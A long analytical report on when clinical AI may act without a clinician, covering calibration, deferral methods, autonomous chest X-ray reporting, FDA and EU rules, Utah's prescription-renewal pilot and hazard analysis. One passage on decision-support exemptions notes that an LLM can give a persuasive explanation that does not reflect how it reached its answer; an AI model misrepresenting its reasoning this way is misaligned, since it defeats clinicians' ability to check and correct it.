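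An AI can rank patients perfectly and still be badly calibrated. If it reports a 0.1% cancer risk for women whose true risk is 0.5%, it will clear them when it should have sent them to a human. Among 10,000 such women, the hospital would expect to miss 10 cancers but would miss 50. Checking for this is slow because cancers are rare among women with low scores. By the rule of three, a hospital would need to follow about 1,500 of them and find no cancer to show with 95% confidence that their risk is below 0.2%.

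Calibration can also fail when the software moves to a new place. A score that corresponds to a 0.2% risk in a screening programme with 6 cancers per 1,000 women would correspond to a risk of about 3.6% in a clinic with 100 per 1,000, even if the software separated ill women from healthy ones equally well in both places. Unless someone recalibrates it, the software will clear women who should see a doctor.

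An AI ought to report low confidence on unfamiliar inputs, such as images from a new scanner or a type of tumour missing from its training data. However, Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, note that neural networks are known to be overconfident and that researchers don't agree on the best way to calculate a confidence score. The score is still useful because, on average, it is lower for wrong answers and unfamiliar inputs than for right answers.

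Errors the AI makes with high confidence are the dangerous ones, because a score cutoff doesn't catch them. If the AI gives a strange-looking cancer a probability of 0.01%, no one reviews the case, even if the hospital lowers the cutoff from 0.3% to 0.1%. To catch such a case, the hospital needs safeguards that don't depend on the score. It can exclude inputs the AI was not built for, as Kelly and colleagues' mammography software did with breast implants. It can also send cases to a human based on the AI's known weaknesses. For example, Jia and colleagues cite a prostate cancer tool that performed poorly on tumours altered by hormone therapy. A hospital could have a pathologist review every patient who has had that treatment, because the treatment is in the medical record even if the AI can't detect its effects.

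### Learning to defer and CoDoC

Developers can improve the reject rule by using what they know about the clinician's accuracy on different kinds of case. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018), in *Predict Responsibly*, called this learning to defer. Developers collect past cases that include both the true diagnosis and a clinician's decision, and add "defer" to the model's possible outputs. During training, the model is penalized for giving a wrong answer or for deferring a case that the clinician got wrong. Developers can also add a penalty for each deferral to account for the clinician's time.

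A model trained this way may keep a case on which it has low confidence because clinicians do even worse on such cases, or defer one on which it has fairly high confidence because clinicians almost never get such cases wrong. But it learns from the decisions of particular clinicians, so it may defer the wrong cases if those clinicians leave or lose skill. The method also requires training a model, which a hospital using a vendor's finished product usually can't do.

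CoDoC, short for Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow, gets round the second problem. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2023), mostly at Google, describe it in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*. It is an add-on that needs only the existing AI's scores, not the images:

1. The existing AI gives each of a set of past cases a score between 0 and 1.
2. The hospital adds the clinicians' decision and the true diagnosis for each case.
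3. CoDoC estimates how accurate the AI and the clinicians were at each level of the score, for ill and healthy patients separately.
4. It finds the range of scores in which the clinicians' decisions give better results, given the hospital's chosen balance between misses and false alarms.
5. When a new patient's score falls in that range, clinicians decide in the usual way. Otherwise the AI's answer stands.

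On British mammograms, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false alarms than two human readers with arbitration, without missing more cancers, and reduced the clinicians' workload by 66%. For tuberculosis, it reduced false alarms by 5% to 15% with three of the five commercial AI systems tested, so the gain depends on which AI is used. The researchers calculated these results from recorded cases. In a working clinic, radiologists would know they were seeing only the cases the software had deferred to them, and might read them differently.

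Jia and colleagues object that CoDoC follows a confident AI even when the decision is important enough to need a person. Weighting misses more heavily would partly answer this objection, because CoDoC would then defer more cases to a person. But two patients can have the same score and face very different consequences from an error. CoDoC also can't catch a confident mistake if the AI gets most cases with that score right.

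### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the model's single answer with a set of possible answers and limits how often that set leaves out the correct one. To guarantee that the set includes the correct diagnosis at least 90% of the time, developers run the model on cases with known diagnoses and record the score it gave the correct diagnosis in each. They then choose a cutoff that about 90% of those scores meet. For a new patient, the set contains every diagnosis whose score meets the cutoff. If the set has one diagnosis, the AI might act on it, and if it has several, a doctor decides.

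The guarantee is an average over all patients, so the error rate can be higher among those the AI diagnoses without review. A 90% guarantee permits 100 errors in 1,000 patients. If 500 of those patients get a single diagnosis, all 100 errors could be among them, which would make 20% of the AI's unreviewed answers wrong. In breast screening, a system that called every woman healthy would meet a 90% guarantee because so few have cancer. Developers can fix that by setting a separate guarantee for women with cancer, but they need enough cancer cases to set it. The guarantee also holds only when new patients resemble those used to set the level, so it doesn't cover unfamiliar inputs.

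Conformal prediction works with LLMs when the possible answers are fixed in advance. In *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering* (2023), Kumar, Lu and colleagues found that its uncertainty estimates closely tracked accuracy, which would make them useful for deciding which cases to defer. In *Benchmarking LLMs via Uncertainty Quantification* (2024), Ye, Yang and colleagues found that a more accurate model could have higher uncertainty than a less accurate one. A hospital that switches to a more accurate LLM therefore can't assume it will defer fewer cases.

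Asking an LLM how sure it is works less well. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, found that the models they tested tended to give confidence percentages that were too high. All of these tests used models that are now several generations old, and newer ones may be better calibrated. But a multiple-choice exam is an easier setting than a clinic, where there is no list of options that includes the right diagnosis.

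### Delegating defined groups of patients

Jia and colleagues want hospitals to delegate some groups of patients entirely to AI, instead of having a clinician approve every output. They propose three pathways: AI only, clinician only, and clinician and AI together.

The hospital first decides whether the task is suitable for AI. Reading images usually is, because it depends less on the rest of the patient's history than intensive care does. The hospital then specifies which images the AI may read, which answers it may give and which patients it may handle. Within those limits, the hospital chooses a pathway based on the patient's medical history, the importance of the decision, the AI's confidence, and the known weaknesses of both the AI and the clinicians.

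The proposal's example is COBIx, software that examines biopsies of the large bowel. These biopsies make up about 10% of tissue requests in laboratories, and 30% to 40% of them are normal. Under the proposal, the AI could report some of the normal biopsies by itself, but a pathologist would see any biopsy the AI classified as abnormal, however high its confidence.

In the worked example, by contrast, the software recalls women with a high probability of cancer on its own. Jia and colleagues' version seems better for bowel biopsies, because "abnormal" covers everything from harmless changes to cancer, and a person has to work out what is wrong before anyone can treat it. Recalling a woman after a mammogram only sends her to doctors who will examine her further.

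The main advantage of not relying on a score cutoff alone is that a hospital can use information the image doesn't contain. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if the chest X-ray is normal. A hospital could send the X-rays of all such patients to a radiologist regardless of the score, as long as the requesting doctor records the symptoms.

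### ChestLink and normal chest X-rays

ChestLink was the first AI system to receive European certification for reporting normal chest X-rays by itself. The Lithuanian company Oxipit developed it, and the imaging company Sectra now owns it, according to AuntMinnie's *Sectra completes acquisition of AI firm Oxipit*. It uses only the lower of the two cutoffs in the worked example. When it rates an X-ray as normal with high confidence, it writes the report, and every other X-ray goes to a radiologist. It reports only on adults X-rayed standing up, with the beam passing from back to front.

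Three studies compared its answers with radiologists' readings of existing X-rays:

| Setting | X-rays | Normal X-rays | Normal X-rays cleared | Share of all X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish primary care | 9,579 | 4,644 | 1,692 (36.4%) | 17.7% |
| Four Danish hospitals | 1,529 | 429 | 120 (28.0%) | 7.8% |
| British inpatients and outpatients | 82,761 | 37,048 | 9,821 (26.5%) | 11.9% |

ChestLink removes more work where more patients are healthy. The Danish hospitals had the sickest patients and gained the least.

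*Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, a Danish study by Plesner, Müller and colleagues, found that ChestLink wrongly cleared 10 of 1,100 abnormal X-rays, a sensitivity of 99.1%. Only one of the ten was critical, and Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports* describes it as a subtle sign of pneumonia. But ChestLink cleared only 130 X-rays, so nearly 8% of its "normal" reports were for abnormal X-rays. A doctor who receives a "normal" report needs to know that figure more than the sensitivity.

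The radiologists' original reports had a sensitivity of 72.3% for any abnormality and 93.5% for critical ones. ChestLink's higher sensitivity is less impressive than it looks, because it only had to avoid calling an abnormal X-ray clearly normal, and it did not clear 309 of the 429 normal X-rays.

*Using artificial intelligence to detect chest X-rays with no significant findings* (Keski-Filppula, Nikki and colleagues, 2022), the Finnish study, reports nine misses: four slightly enlarged hearts, four slightly cloudy areas of lung and one small collection of fluid. The number depends heavily on what counts as a miss. ChestLink had cleared 156 X-rays on which the original radiologist reported something abnormal, but two of the researchers reviewed them and judged 147 of the findings insignificant or mistaken. Counting nine misses, 0.5% of the cleared X-rays were cleared wrongly, but counting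 all 156 would make it 9%. Many of the 147 were things like healed rib fractures, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to patient safety. However, the reviewers also dismissed findings visible only from the side, because the software could not yet analyse side views. Another of the researchers worked for Oxipit.

The British results are from a conference summary, AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting*. Clinicians disagreed with ChestLink about 426 of the X-rays it called normal. Fifteen of those disagreements were clinically significant, or roughly one for every 650 X-rays ChestLink called normal.

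A rival product, Annalise, did slightly worse in a year-long shadow deployment at five NHS sites. *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports 31 clinically significant misses among the 12,422 X-rays that the software called normal, a rate of 0.25%, or one in 400. The misses were 0.05% of all 63,083 X-rays, but radiologists would still have read most of those.

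In another Danish study, Plesner's team used a different commercial tool and varied the cutoff. RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-Rays* reports that the tool could clear 24.5% to 52.7% of the unremarkable X-rays with at least 98% sensitivity. It missed a 67-year-old woman's tumour at the loosest cutoff but caught it at the two stricter ones. The tool had fewer critical misses than the radiologists' reports, but its mistakes were more serious on average. Plesner thinks this is because radiologists take the patient's symptoms into account, and concludes that software must be more sensitive than a radiologist before it works alone.

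Published figures for the share of X-rays that AI can clear vary so widely that they are almost meaningless without the number of misses. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 11 studies in which the share ranged from 15% to 99.8%. The system with the highest share missed a third of the abnormal X-rays. The review concludes that such systems are ready for clinical practice, which seems too confident because only two of the studies were prospective and five had a high risk of bias.

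ChestLink is in use, but little evidence has been published from sites where it works without supervision. A clinic in Kaunas uses it for preventive check-ups of workers and drivers, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Oxipit secures Lithuanian ChestLink contract*. These are good patients to start with because most should be healthy. Leiden University Medical Centre found that ChestLink could clear 15% to 20% of its chest X-rays, but a physician still validates the results, which Oxipit's *Transforming radiology workflows* attributes to Dutch and European law. Leiden reads 80 to 100 X-rays a day at three to four minutes each, so full autonomy would save at most about 80 minutes of reading a day.

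### What radiologists object to

Radiologists disagree less about letting AI report normal X-rays on its own than about autonomous reporting in general. At a 2025 debate that Carey describes in *Is AI ready for autonomous reads of chest x-rays?*, Saurabh Jha of the University of Pennsylvania compared a chest X-ray to a white blood cell count, which a machine reports without a pathologist confirming it. His opponent, Warren Gefter, said that AI was not accurate or reliable enough to interpret chest X-rays without a radiologist, but that it does well at identifying normal ones. He favoured passing uncertain findings to a radiologist. *Beyond autonomy* (2026), a commentary that calls for AI "teammates" instead of autonomous systems, also makes an exception for normal X-rays.

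Jha's comparison is weaker than it first appears, because a blood count is a number the doctor interprets, whereas "normal" is already an interpretation. Nash and colleagues point out that radiologists have no standard definition of "normal". An X-ray that is normal for an elderly patient with chronic lung disease may be alarming in a healthy 20-year-old. The Finnish results show how much the error rate depends on the definition. Nash and colleagues want professional bodies or regulators to agree on a definition before hospitals use these systems, and manufacturers to disclose the one they used.

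They also worry about the radiologists who read the remaining X-rays. Without the easy cases, their work becomes harder and more tiring, and they may become less sure of what normal looks like. Trainees would see fewer normal X-rays, although recognising one with confidence can be harder than spotting disease. Because the software doesn't clear most normal X-rays, radiologists who treat "not cleared" as a warning may order tests that patients don't need.

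The most serious problem with letting AI clear X-rays on its own is that it removes the usual way of finding errors, which is to compare the AI's reading with a radiologist's. If the AI misses something on an X-ray that nobody else reads, the hospital may not find out until the patient comes back sicker. Gefter said that autonomous AI would need a way to detect falling performance continuously and in real time, and that reliable methods for this don't yet exist.

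Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists read a random selection of the cleared X-rays, which would also give trainees normal ones to study. Rare errors would be slow to appear, as with the audits Price proposes. At the British study's rate, a hospital that checked 100 cleared X-rays a month would find a significant miss only about every six or seven months.

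## Choosing which tasks AI may do without a clinician

Someone has to allow an AI system to do a task before a cutoff can determine which cases it handles on its own. American regulators have so far made this decision one product at a time, but the FDA is now considering a general method for deciding how much independence AI should have in a given task.

### The FDA's risk grid

The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, proposes placing each function of a device on a grid. One axis is what the software does. Lenz lists its four steps: giving information without directing anyone, directing someone towards an action, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting with full autonomy. The other axis is the harm that could follow if somebody relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe.

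The paper's examples appear in Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), an account by a consultancy that takes medical software through FDA review.

| What the software does | Advises or acts alone | Harm if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy | Advises | Lower |
| Tells a patient how to adjust long-acting insulin | Advises | Higher |
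| Tells someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital | Advises | Higher |
| Prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Acts alone | Lower |
| Starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke | Acts alone | Higher |

Software that only gives advice can still be high risk. Advice to use the wrong cream for a rash will probably prolong the itching, but advice to take too much insulin can kill. Risk also varies among the tasks that software performs autonomously. Prescribing antibiotics for strep is lower risk because a test has already confirmed the infection and a course of antibiotics is usually safe. Giving clot-dissolving drugs for a stroke is higher risk because they can save a patient whose stroke comes from a blocked artery but kill one whose stroke comes from a bleed.

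The FDA would judge how directive an output is by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction would not make it less directive. The agency is also considering whether software for patients is riskier than the same software for clinicians, because patients may be less able to spot a bad answer, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). A chatbot may start with general information and become more directive as the conversation goes on. Sending everyone to hospital would also count as a failure, because needless emergency visits do harm.

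The grid is a sensible start, but it leaves out two considerations that matter for an oversight threshold. The first is delay. Autonomous stroke treatment belongs in the riskiest corner because a wrong decision can kill, but brain tissue also dies while the patient waits for a doctor. The right amount of oversight depends on both the risk of error and the harm from waiting.

The second question is whether the supervising clinician improves the result. Lenz compares the grid to the usual engineering method, in which risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. On that reading, errors become more likely to cause harm as software gains autonomy and clinicians oversee it less. That is true when clinicians correct more errors than they introduce. They may not do so when the AI is accurate, so a regulator would need evidence about the clinicians as well as the software.

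The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports using two axes but objects that the FDA has given no clear criteria for placing a device on either one. Two companies could describe similar products differently and face different requirements. The Chamber also fears that sharp boundaries would lead manufacturers to design products with the categories in mind instead of the risks. Its members would like lighter regulation, but this worry seems justified. A company might replace "take 22 units of insulin" with "many people in your position take 22 units" and claim that its product no longer gives instructions.

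The Chamber also wants the FDA to consider urgency and the qualifications of any human reviewer, which would partly fill both gaps in the grid.

### A request for comment, not a policy

The FDA describes the paper as a basis for discussion. It is neither draft nor final guidance, proposes no change in policy, and leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the grid is not tied to the FDA's three existing device classes or to any particular amount of evidence. Developers therefore can't use a product's position on the grid to determine what the FDA would require.

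Comments to the FDA closed on 19 October 2026. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports in *GenAI* that the agency received more than 500. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the agency was still planning a policy in early November.

Formal rules could take years. Covington notes that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, an action plan in 2021, and its main guidance documents years later. Congress may act separately. ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* describes a draft by Senator Bill Cassidy, a physician, that would specify which AI products the FDA oversees and which go to the federal office for health information technology. He is taking comments until 1 December.

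Until then, developers have to infer the FDA's limits from the products it has authorised.

### Diabetic eye disease

The clearest precedent dates from April 2018, when the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, to screen adults with diabetes for retinopathy without a clinician interpreting the images. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's retinas, and the software determines whether the patient has more than mild retinopathy. Patients who do are sent to an eye specialist, and the rest come back in a year.

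Michael Abràmoff and colleagues published the pivotal trial, which Sánchez cites, in 2018. It included 900 people with diabetes at ten American primary care sites. Among the 819 people whose results the researchers could analyse, the software had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, above the targets of 85% and 82.5% set before the trial.

About 24% of those people had the disease. Among 1,000 similar patients, the software would flag 209 of the 240 with the disease and miss 31. It would clear 689 healthy patients and send 71 to a specialist unnecessarily. About 4% of the patients it cleared would therefore have the disease, compared with the 0.5% of cleared X-rays that the Finnish researchers counted as ChestLink's mistakes.

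Letting software screen for diabetic retinopathy without a clinician is easier to accept for several reasons. The disease usually progresses slowly, so next year's screening may find what the software missed. A specialist examines everyone the software flags before any treatment begins. And many people with diabetes never get their eyes examined.

ACCESS, a later randomised trial of 164 young people with diabetes, shows how important that last point is. Everyone offered an autonomous AI examination at their diabetes clinic completed it, while only 22% of those referred to an eye specialist had an examination within six months. However accurate the specialists were, they could not detect disease in the patients they didn't examine. But retinopathy is uncommon at that age, so the trial is evidence about attendance, not about how much sight the software saves.

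The FDA has since authorised competing products, including EyeArt and AEYE-DS, and American clinics have had a billing code for autonomous retinal screening since 2021. Adoption was slow at first. Kevin Wu and colleagues found only about 15,000 claims for this kind of screening in the American insurance claims they searched from 2018 to mid-2023, although more than 30 million people in the country have diabetes. Permission to screen without a clinician evidently didn't make clinics buy the camera, train the staff or find time for the examination.

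### UpDoc's insulin dosing

On 23 December 2025 the FDA cleared UpDoc, which helps people with diabetes adjust their insulin between appointments. A clinician sets the patient's targets and dose limits. The patient then talks to an LLM-based assistant, but fixed rules determine the dose. Innolitics describes these rules as deterministic, meaning that the same readings always produce the same dose.

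This design puts the human decision before the AI acts rather than after. Suppose a doctor sets a maximum of 40 units of insulin and lets the dose rise by two units when morning blood sugar is too high. If the patient reports 180 and the LLM records 280, the rules still add only two units. The limits give less protection when the patient's blood sugar is low. If the patient reports a dangerously low 60 and the LLM records 160, the rules might raise the dose when they should lower it. A safe product would have to repeat the number back to the patient or take it directly from the meter.

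Some evidence supports the general approach. In 2023 Ashwin Nayak, Sharif Vakili (who now runs UpDoc) and colleagues published a trial in which a voice assistant adjusted insulin for people with type 2 diabetes. After eight weeks, 13 of the 16 patients using it had their blood sugar under control, compared with 4 of the 16 receiving standard care. With 32 patients, the trial was much too small to rule out rare dosing errors.

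It is unclear whether UpDoc counts as the first generative AI device. Innolitics calls it a narrow, clinician-supervised LLM function that the FDA has cleared, but months later the government told MedTech Dive that the agency had authorised no device using generative AI. Officials may regard the fixed protocol as the device and the LLM as its interface. If so, the clearance is a weaker precedent for LLMs that choose a treatment themselves.

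### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has gone further in giving AI autonomy. In January 2026 the state announced a 12-month agreement with Doctronic, a start-up whose AI renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. American states regulate the practice of medicine, while the FDA regulates devices, and software that prescribes seems to count as both. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, quotes Zach Boyd, who directs the state's AI policy office, on devices "purporting to practice medicine."

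State and federal law don't ordinarily let AI handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Utah waived its requirements, and the FDA signalled that it didn't plan to intervene. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) explains that the state agreed not to enforce its rules on unprofessional conduct against Doctronic as long as the company follows a contract that includes safety and privacy protections.

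In Doctronic's pilot, the patient confirms that they are in Utah and answers questions about their health. The AI checks their prescription history and either sends a renewal to the pharmacy or refers the case to a doctor. The pilot covers about 190 common drugs that a clinician has already prescribed. It excludes injectables and drugs for pain or ADHD, and the AI may not start a new drug or change a treatment plan. Doctronic carries malpractice insurance for the system.

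Physicians review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, and then the AI may handle that class by itself. Even if the physicians found no dangerous renewals among the 250, the true rate could still be about 1.2% (3/250). A safe record with one class is also weak evidence that the AI will be safe with the next, because the drugs have different side effects and need different blood tests.

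In May the state published results from the first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the percentages, which work out as follows for every 1,000 requests:

| AI's decision | Physician's view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Renewal appropriate | 655 |
| Renew | More information needed first | 65 |
| Refer to a physician | Referral appropriate | 193 |
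| Refer to a physician | Referral too cautious | 87 |

Without review, 65 of every 1,000 patients would have received a renewal that a physician wasn't ready to approve. Some only needed a laboratory result confirmed, and most would probably have come to no harm. Still, 9% of the renewals is a high rate for a task that Utah chose because it was routine. Before the launch, Doctronic had told the state that its system matched physicians' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 cases. Those were urgent care cases that the company reviewed itself, so they were not a good test of renewing prescriptions.

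The 91% agreement isn't strong evidence either. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, as Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes, and the sample was small. They judged each request from information the AI had gathered, so they could easily have missed a problem it never asked about. Utah has started an independent review. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) also examines whether Doctronic should have to consult the records kept by the patient's usual provider. Those records could supply some of the missing test results, but requiring them would exclude patients whose records the company can't obtain.

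In August, Utah's AI pilot was still in its first phase, with a physician reviewing every prescription renewal. Early news reports had described the pilot as renewing prescriptions without physicians, but there are no results yet for that autonomous version.

The state's medical licensing board, which learned of the agreement only after it had begun, asked in April for the pilot to stop. Its members argued that a renewal is a chance to reassess the patient, adjust the dose and check for side effects or new drug interactions. According to Axios' *AI doctors without guardrails* (2026), state officials refused and pointed to the safeguards in the agreement. Doctronic's founders reply that a shortage of doctors is the greater danger. They have a point, because a patient who runs out of blood pressure tablets while waiting for an appointment can also come to harm. But the pilot's results do not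 support one founder's claim that the AI is "infinitely safer than a human doctor".

Michelle Mello of Stanford worries about scope creep, in which a company makes large changes to an accepted system with less scrutiny than the system first received. Utah could limit that risk by requiring a full review of each new drug class and each major model update.

### Decision support outside device review

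The FDA's grid does not apply to software that the law does not treat as a medical device. In 2016 Congress excluded certain decision-support tools for health professionals. To qualify, a tool must not analyse medical images or signals, and the professional must be able to review the basis for its recommendation instead of relying mainly on the recommendation.

The FDA's updated guidance from January 2026 describes which functions fall outside the definition of a device and when the agency may choose not to enforce its requirements, as Legal 500's *What Investors Should Be Asking Before They Fund An AI-Enabled Medtech Company* (2026) explains. The FDA previously treated software as a device if it gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options. It now generally won't enforce device requirements against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the tool meets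 the other conditions.

Mammography software and ChestLink still need FDA review because they analyse images. UpDoc doesn't qualify for the exclusion either, since it advises patients. But a tool that reads a doctor's notes and recommends a drug might reach hospitals without FDA review if it explains its recommendation.

The exclusion relies on the clinician as the safeguard, but the legal test is whether the clinician can check the recommendation, not whether those checks are effective. The health workers in Kano, for example, were barely better than chance at choosing the LLM's good suggestions. LLMs also make the test harder to apply because a model can write a persuasive explanation that doesn't reflect how it reached its answer, so a doctor who reviews the explanation may not be reviewing the actual basis for the recommendation.

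The discussion paper doesn't change this policy, and Covington notes that it doesn't settle which generative AI functions count as devices. Many companies are staying outside the boundary until the FDA clarifies it. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer who advises them, told MedTech Dive that "no one really wants to be the guinea pig." General-purpose chatbots are also largely outside the FDA's remit, although people ask them medical questions every day. The agency lets some companies in a pilot called TEMPO use their products with patients before authorisation while they collect data. One of them, Limbic, has an AI voice agent that delivers cognitive behavioural therapy by phone.

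### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law approaches the problem from the other side. Instead of listing tasks that AI may do alone, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act describes what a person must be able to do while a high-risk system is in use. Developers have to design the system so that the people overseeing it can:

- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it is behaving abnormally
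- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely

The list does not require a person to approve each output. The measures have to suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting, so a human on the loop, who monitors the system and can intervene, may be enough. Vara could therefore be right to claim that its monitoring counts as human oversight, although nobody can reverse an output without knowing it is wrong.

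The Act also requires hospitals to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This covers most of the conditions that van de Sande and colleagues set for effective oversight. However, the Act does not mention time, so a hospital could comply by assigning a radiologist who has the authority to override the software but, with only 20 seconds per scan, would catch few of its errors.

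Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems, applies to most diagnostic AI. A medical device that uses AI is high-risk if an independent body must assess it before sale, and EU device law requires this assessment for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. The Act also lists systems that triage emergency patients as high-risk. The device rules cover only products for human patients, so they don't make a mastitis detector high-risk.

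None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply to systems on the Act's own list of high-risk uses, including emergency triage, from 2 December 2027. They will apply to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028, a year later than originally planned.

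The rules for devices may change again before then. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most high-risk duties would not apply to them directly. If this becomes law, Article 14 would bind diagnostic software only as far as the Commission wrote similar requirements into the device rules.

### Licensing AI like a doctor

Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel think device law is the wrong starting point for regulating clinical AI. In a 2026 *JAMA* article, they called the FDA's framework "ill suited to adaptive, general-purpose systems" and proposed licensing clinical AI much as states license doctors, Axios reports. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania has also argued for licensing.

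*FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the FDA's summary of such proposals, which includes training, licensing examinations, supervised practice, periodic re-evaluation and public reporting. For a system like Doctronic's, the first phase in Utah would correspond to supervised practice. A licence would add an examination before that phase and more after it, and patients could read the results.

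The strongest reason for licensing is that nobody can test an LLM on every question a patient might ask. The FDA agrees and says that testing a representative sample of inputs and outputs may be impractical for such systems. Medical schools solve the same problem by examining students on a sample of cases, then supervising them with real patients. The FDA is considering competency tests inspired by this approach, but would keep them within device regulation.

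The Chamber of Commerce objects to the word "competency" because it implies that software has a general ability like a person's. It was commenting on the FDA's paper, not the *JAMA* proposal, but the objection applies even more to a licence. A student who passes an examination on pneumonia has also examined patients and will probably notice if one turns blue, but an LLM's examination score doesn't justify assuming that it would. In the NOHARM tests, every model gave worse advice when researchers changed case details that should have made no difference.

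A doctor's licence is also broad. The law lets a dermatologist prescribe heart drugs, relying on professional judgement, hospital rules and the fear of being sued to discourage it. An AI licence would need a list of permitted tasks, and the longer and more precise the list, the more the licence would resemble an FDA authorisation.

Updates cause another difficulty because a company can replace the model behind its product overnight, whereas a newly qualified doctor changes little in a month. Repeating the examination after every update would be safest, and much of it could be automated. The supervised practice could not, so regulators would have to decide which updates are large enough to require it again.

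It is also unclear who would issue the licences. If each state did, a system could be legal in Utah and forbidden in Nevada. Vakili has warned of such a patchwork of rules if the FDA doesn't lead. Doctronic is already talking to officials in Texas, Arizona and Missouri while considering a national route. A federal licence would avoid the patchwork, but would move part of the regulation of medical practice from the states to the federal government.

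When a medical board suspends a doctor, colleagues can usually take over the patients. But suspending an AI's licence would stop every copy on the same day, perhaps in hundreds of clinics that no longer have the staff to do its work. A regulator might hesitate to do that even with good evidence of harm, so clinics would need a plan for working without the AI before they came to depend on it.

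## Testing for safety and ethical risk before deployment

Before a regulator or hospital can decide what an AI system may do, somebody has to find out how it fails. Suppose a group of clinics wants an LLM to triage people with chest pain, which nurses now do by phone. Patients would describe their pain by text, and the LLM would ask questions and then tell them to call an ambulance, see a clinician that day or wait for an ordinary appointment. The clinics hear from 500 such patients a day, and one in 100 has an emergency such as a heart attack. Most of the others have something like heartburn or a strained muscle. This example is invented, but a real developer would face the same steps.

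### Listing the ways it could do harm

Medical device developers usually start with a hazard analysis under ISO 14971, the international standard for managing device risks. They define what the device is for, list the ways it could hurt someone, rate the severity and probability of each harm, add controls, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard doesn't set an acceptable level, so developers have to choose one, preferably before seeing any results.

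Even the purpose of a device that uses an LLM is hard to define. The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a background paper for an advisory committee, explains that the limits of a device's intended use can be unclear when its model can take on new tasks. For example, someone who describes chest pain may then ask about taking a second heart tablet.

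Part of the chest pain system's hazard table might look like this, before any controls:

| What goes wrong | Severity | Times per 10,000 patients | Possible control |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM tells a patient with an emergency to wait | Critical | 1 | Fixed emergency rules, nurse review |
| LLM sends a patient to hospital needlessly | Minor | 2,000 | Testing on harmless chest pain |
| LLM gives advice about medicines | Serious | 20 | Refer the question to a pharmacist |
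| LLM leaves a symptom out of its summary for the nurse | Serious | 50 | Show the nurse the whole conversation |
| Service fails during a conversation | Critical in an emergency | 10 | Transfer the patient to a nurse by phone |

Needless hospital trips are by far the most common problem, but missed emergencies are the most serious. The LLM misses one in every 100 emergencies, or one per 10,000 patients. If the delay kills or permanently injures a fifth of those people, each patient's risk of death or permanent injury is 1 in 50,000. The clinics have set their limit at 1 in 500,000, so they need to cut the risk to a tenth of its current level.

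ISO 14971 puts safer design first among risk controls, followed by protective measures, then warnings and training. For this system, safer design could mean a fixed rule that anyone who reports fainting or crushing chest pain is told to call an ambulance, regardless of the LLM's output. A message telling patients to seek help if they feel worse ranks lowest, because it relies on someone who may be having a heart attack to decide when to get help.

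### When the control is a clinician

The easiest way to close a tenfold gap between the estimated risk and the limit is to list clinician review in the table. When a nurse reviews every conversation, the nurse must catch at least 90% of the missed emergencies for the system to pass. Catching 95% lowers the risk to 1 in a million, well inside the limit, but catching half lowers it only to 1 in 100,000, five times the limit. A developer who assumes 95% without measuring it has not shown that the system meets the limit.

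ISO 14971 requires developers to verify that each control works, so the nurse's job description isn't enough. Developers could test this by giving nurses conversations in which the LLM wrongly told the patient to wait. Catching 95 out of 100 would not quite be enough, because the 95% confidence interval runs from about 89% to 98%. Catching 190 out of 200 would be enough, because the interval runs from 91% to 97%.

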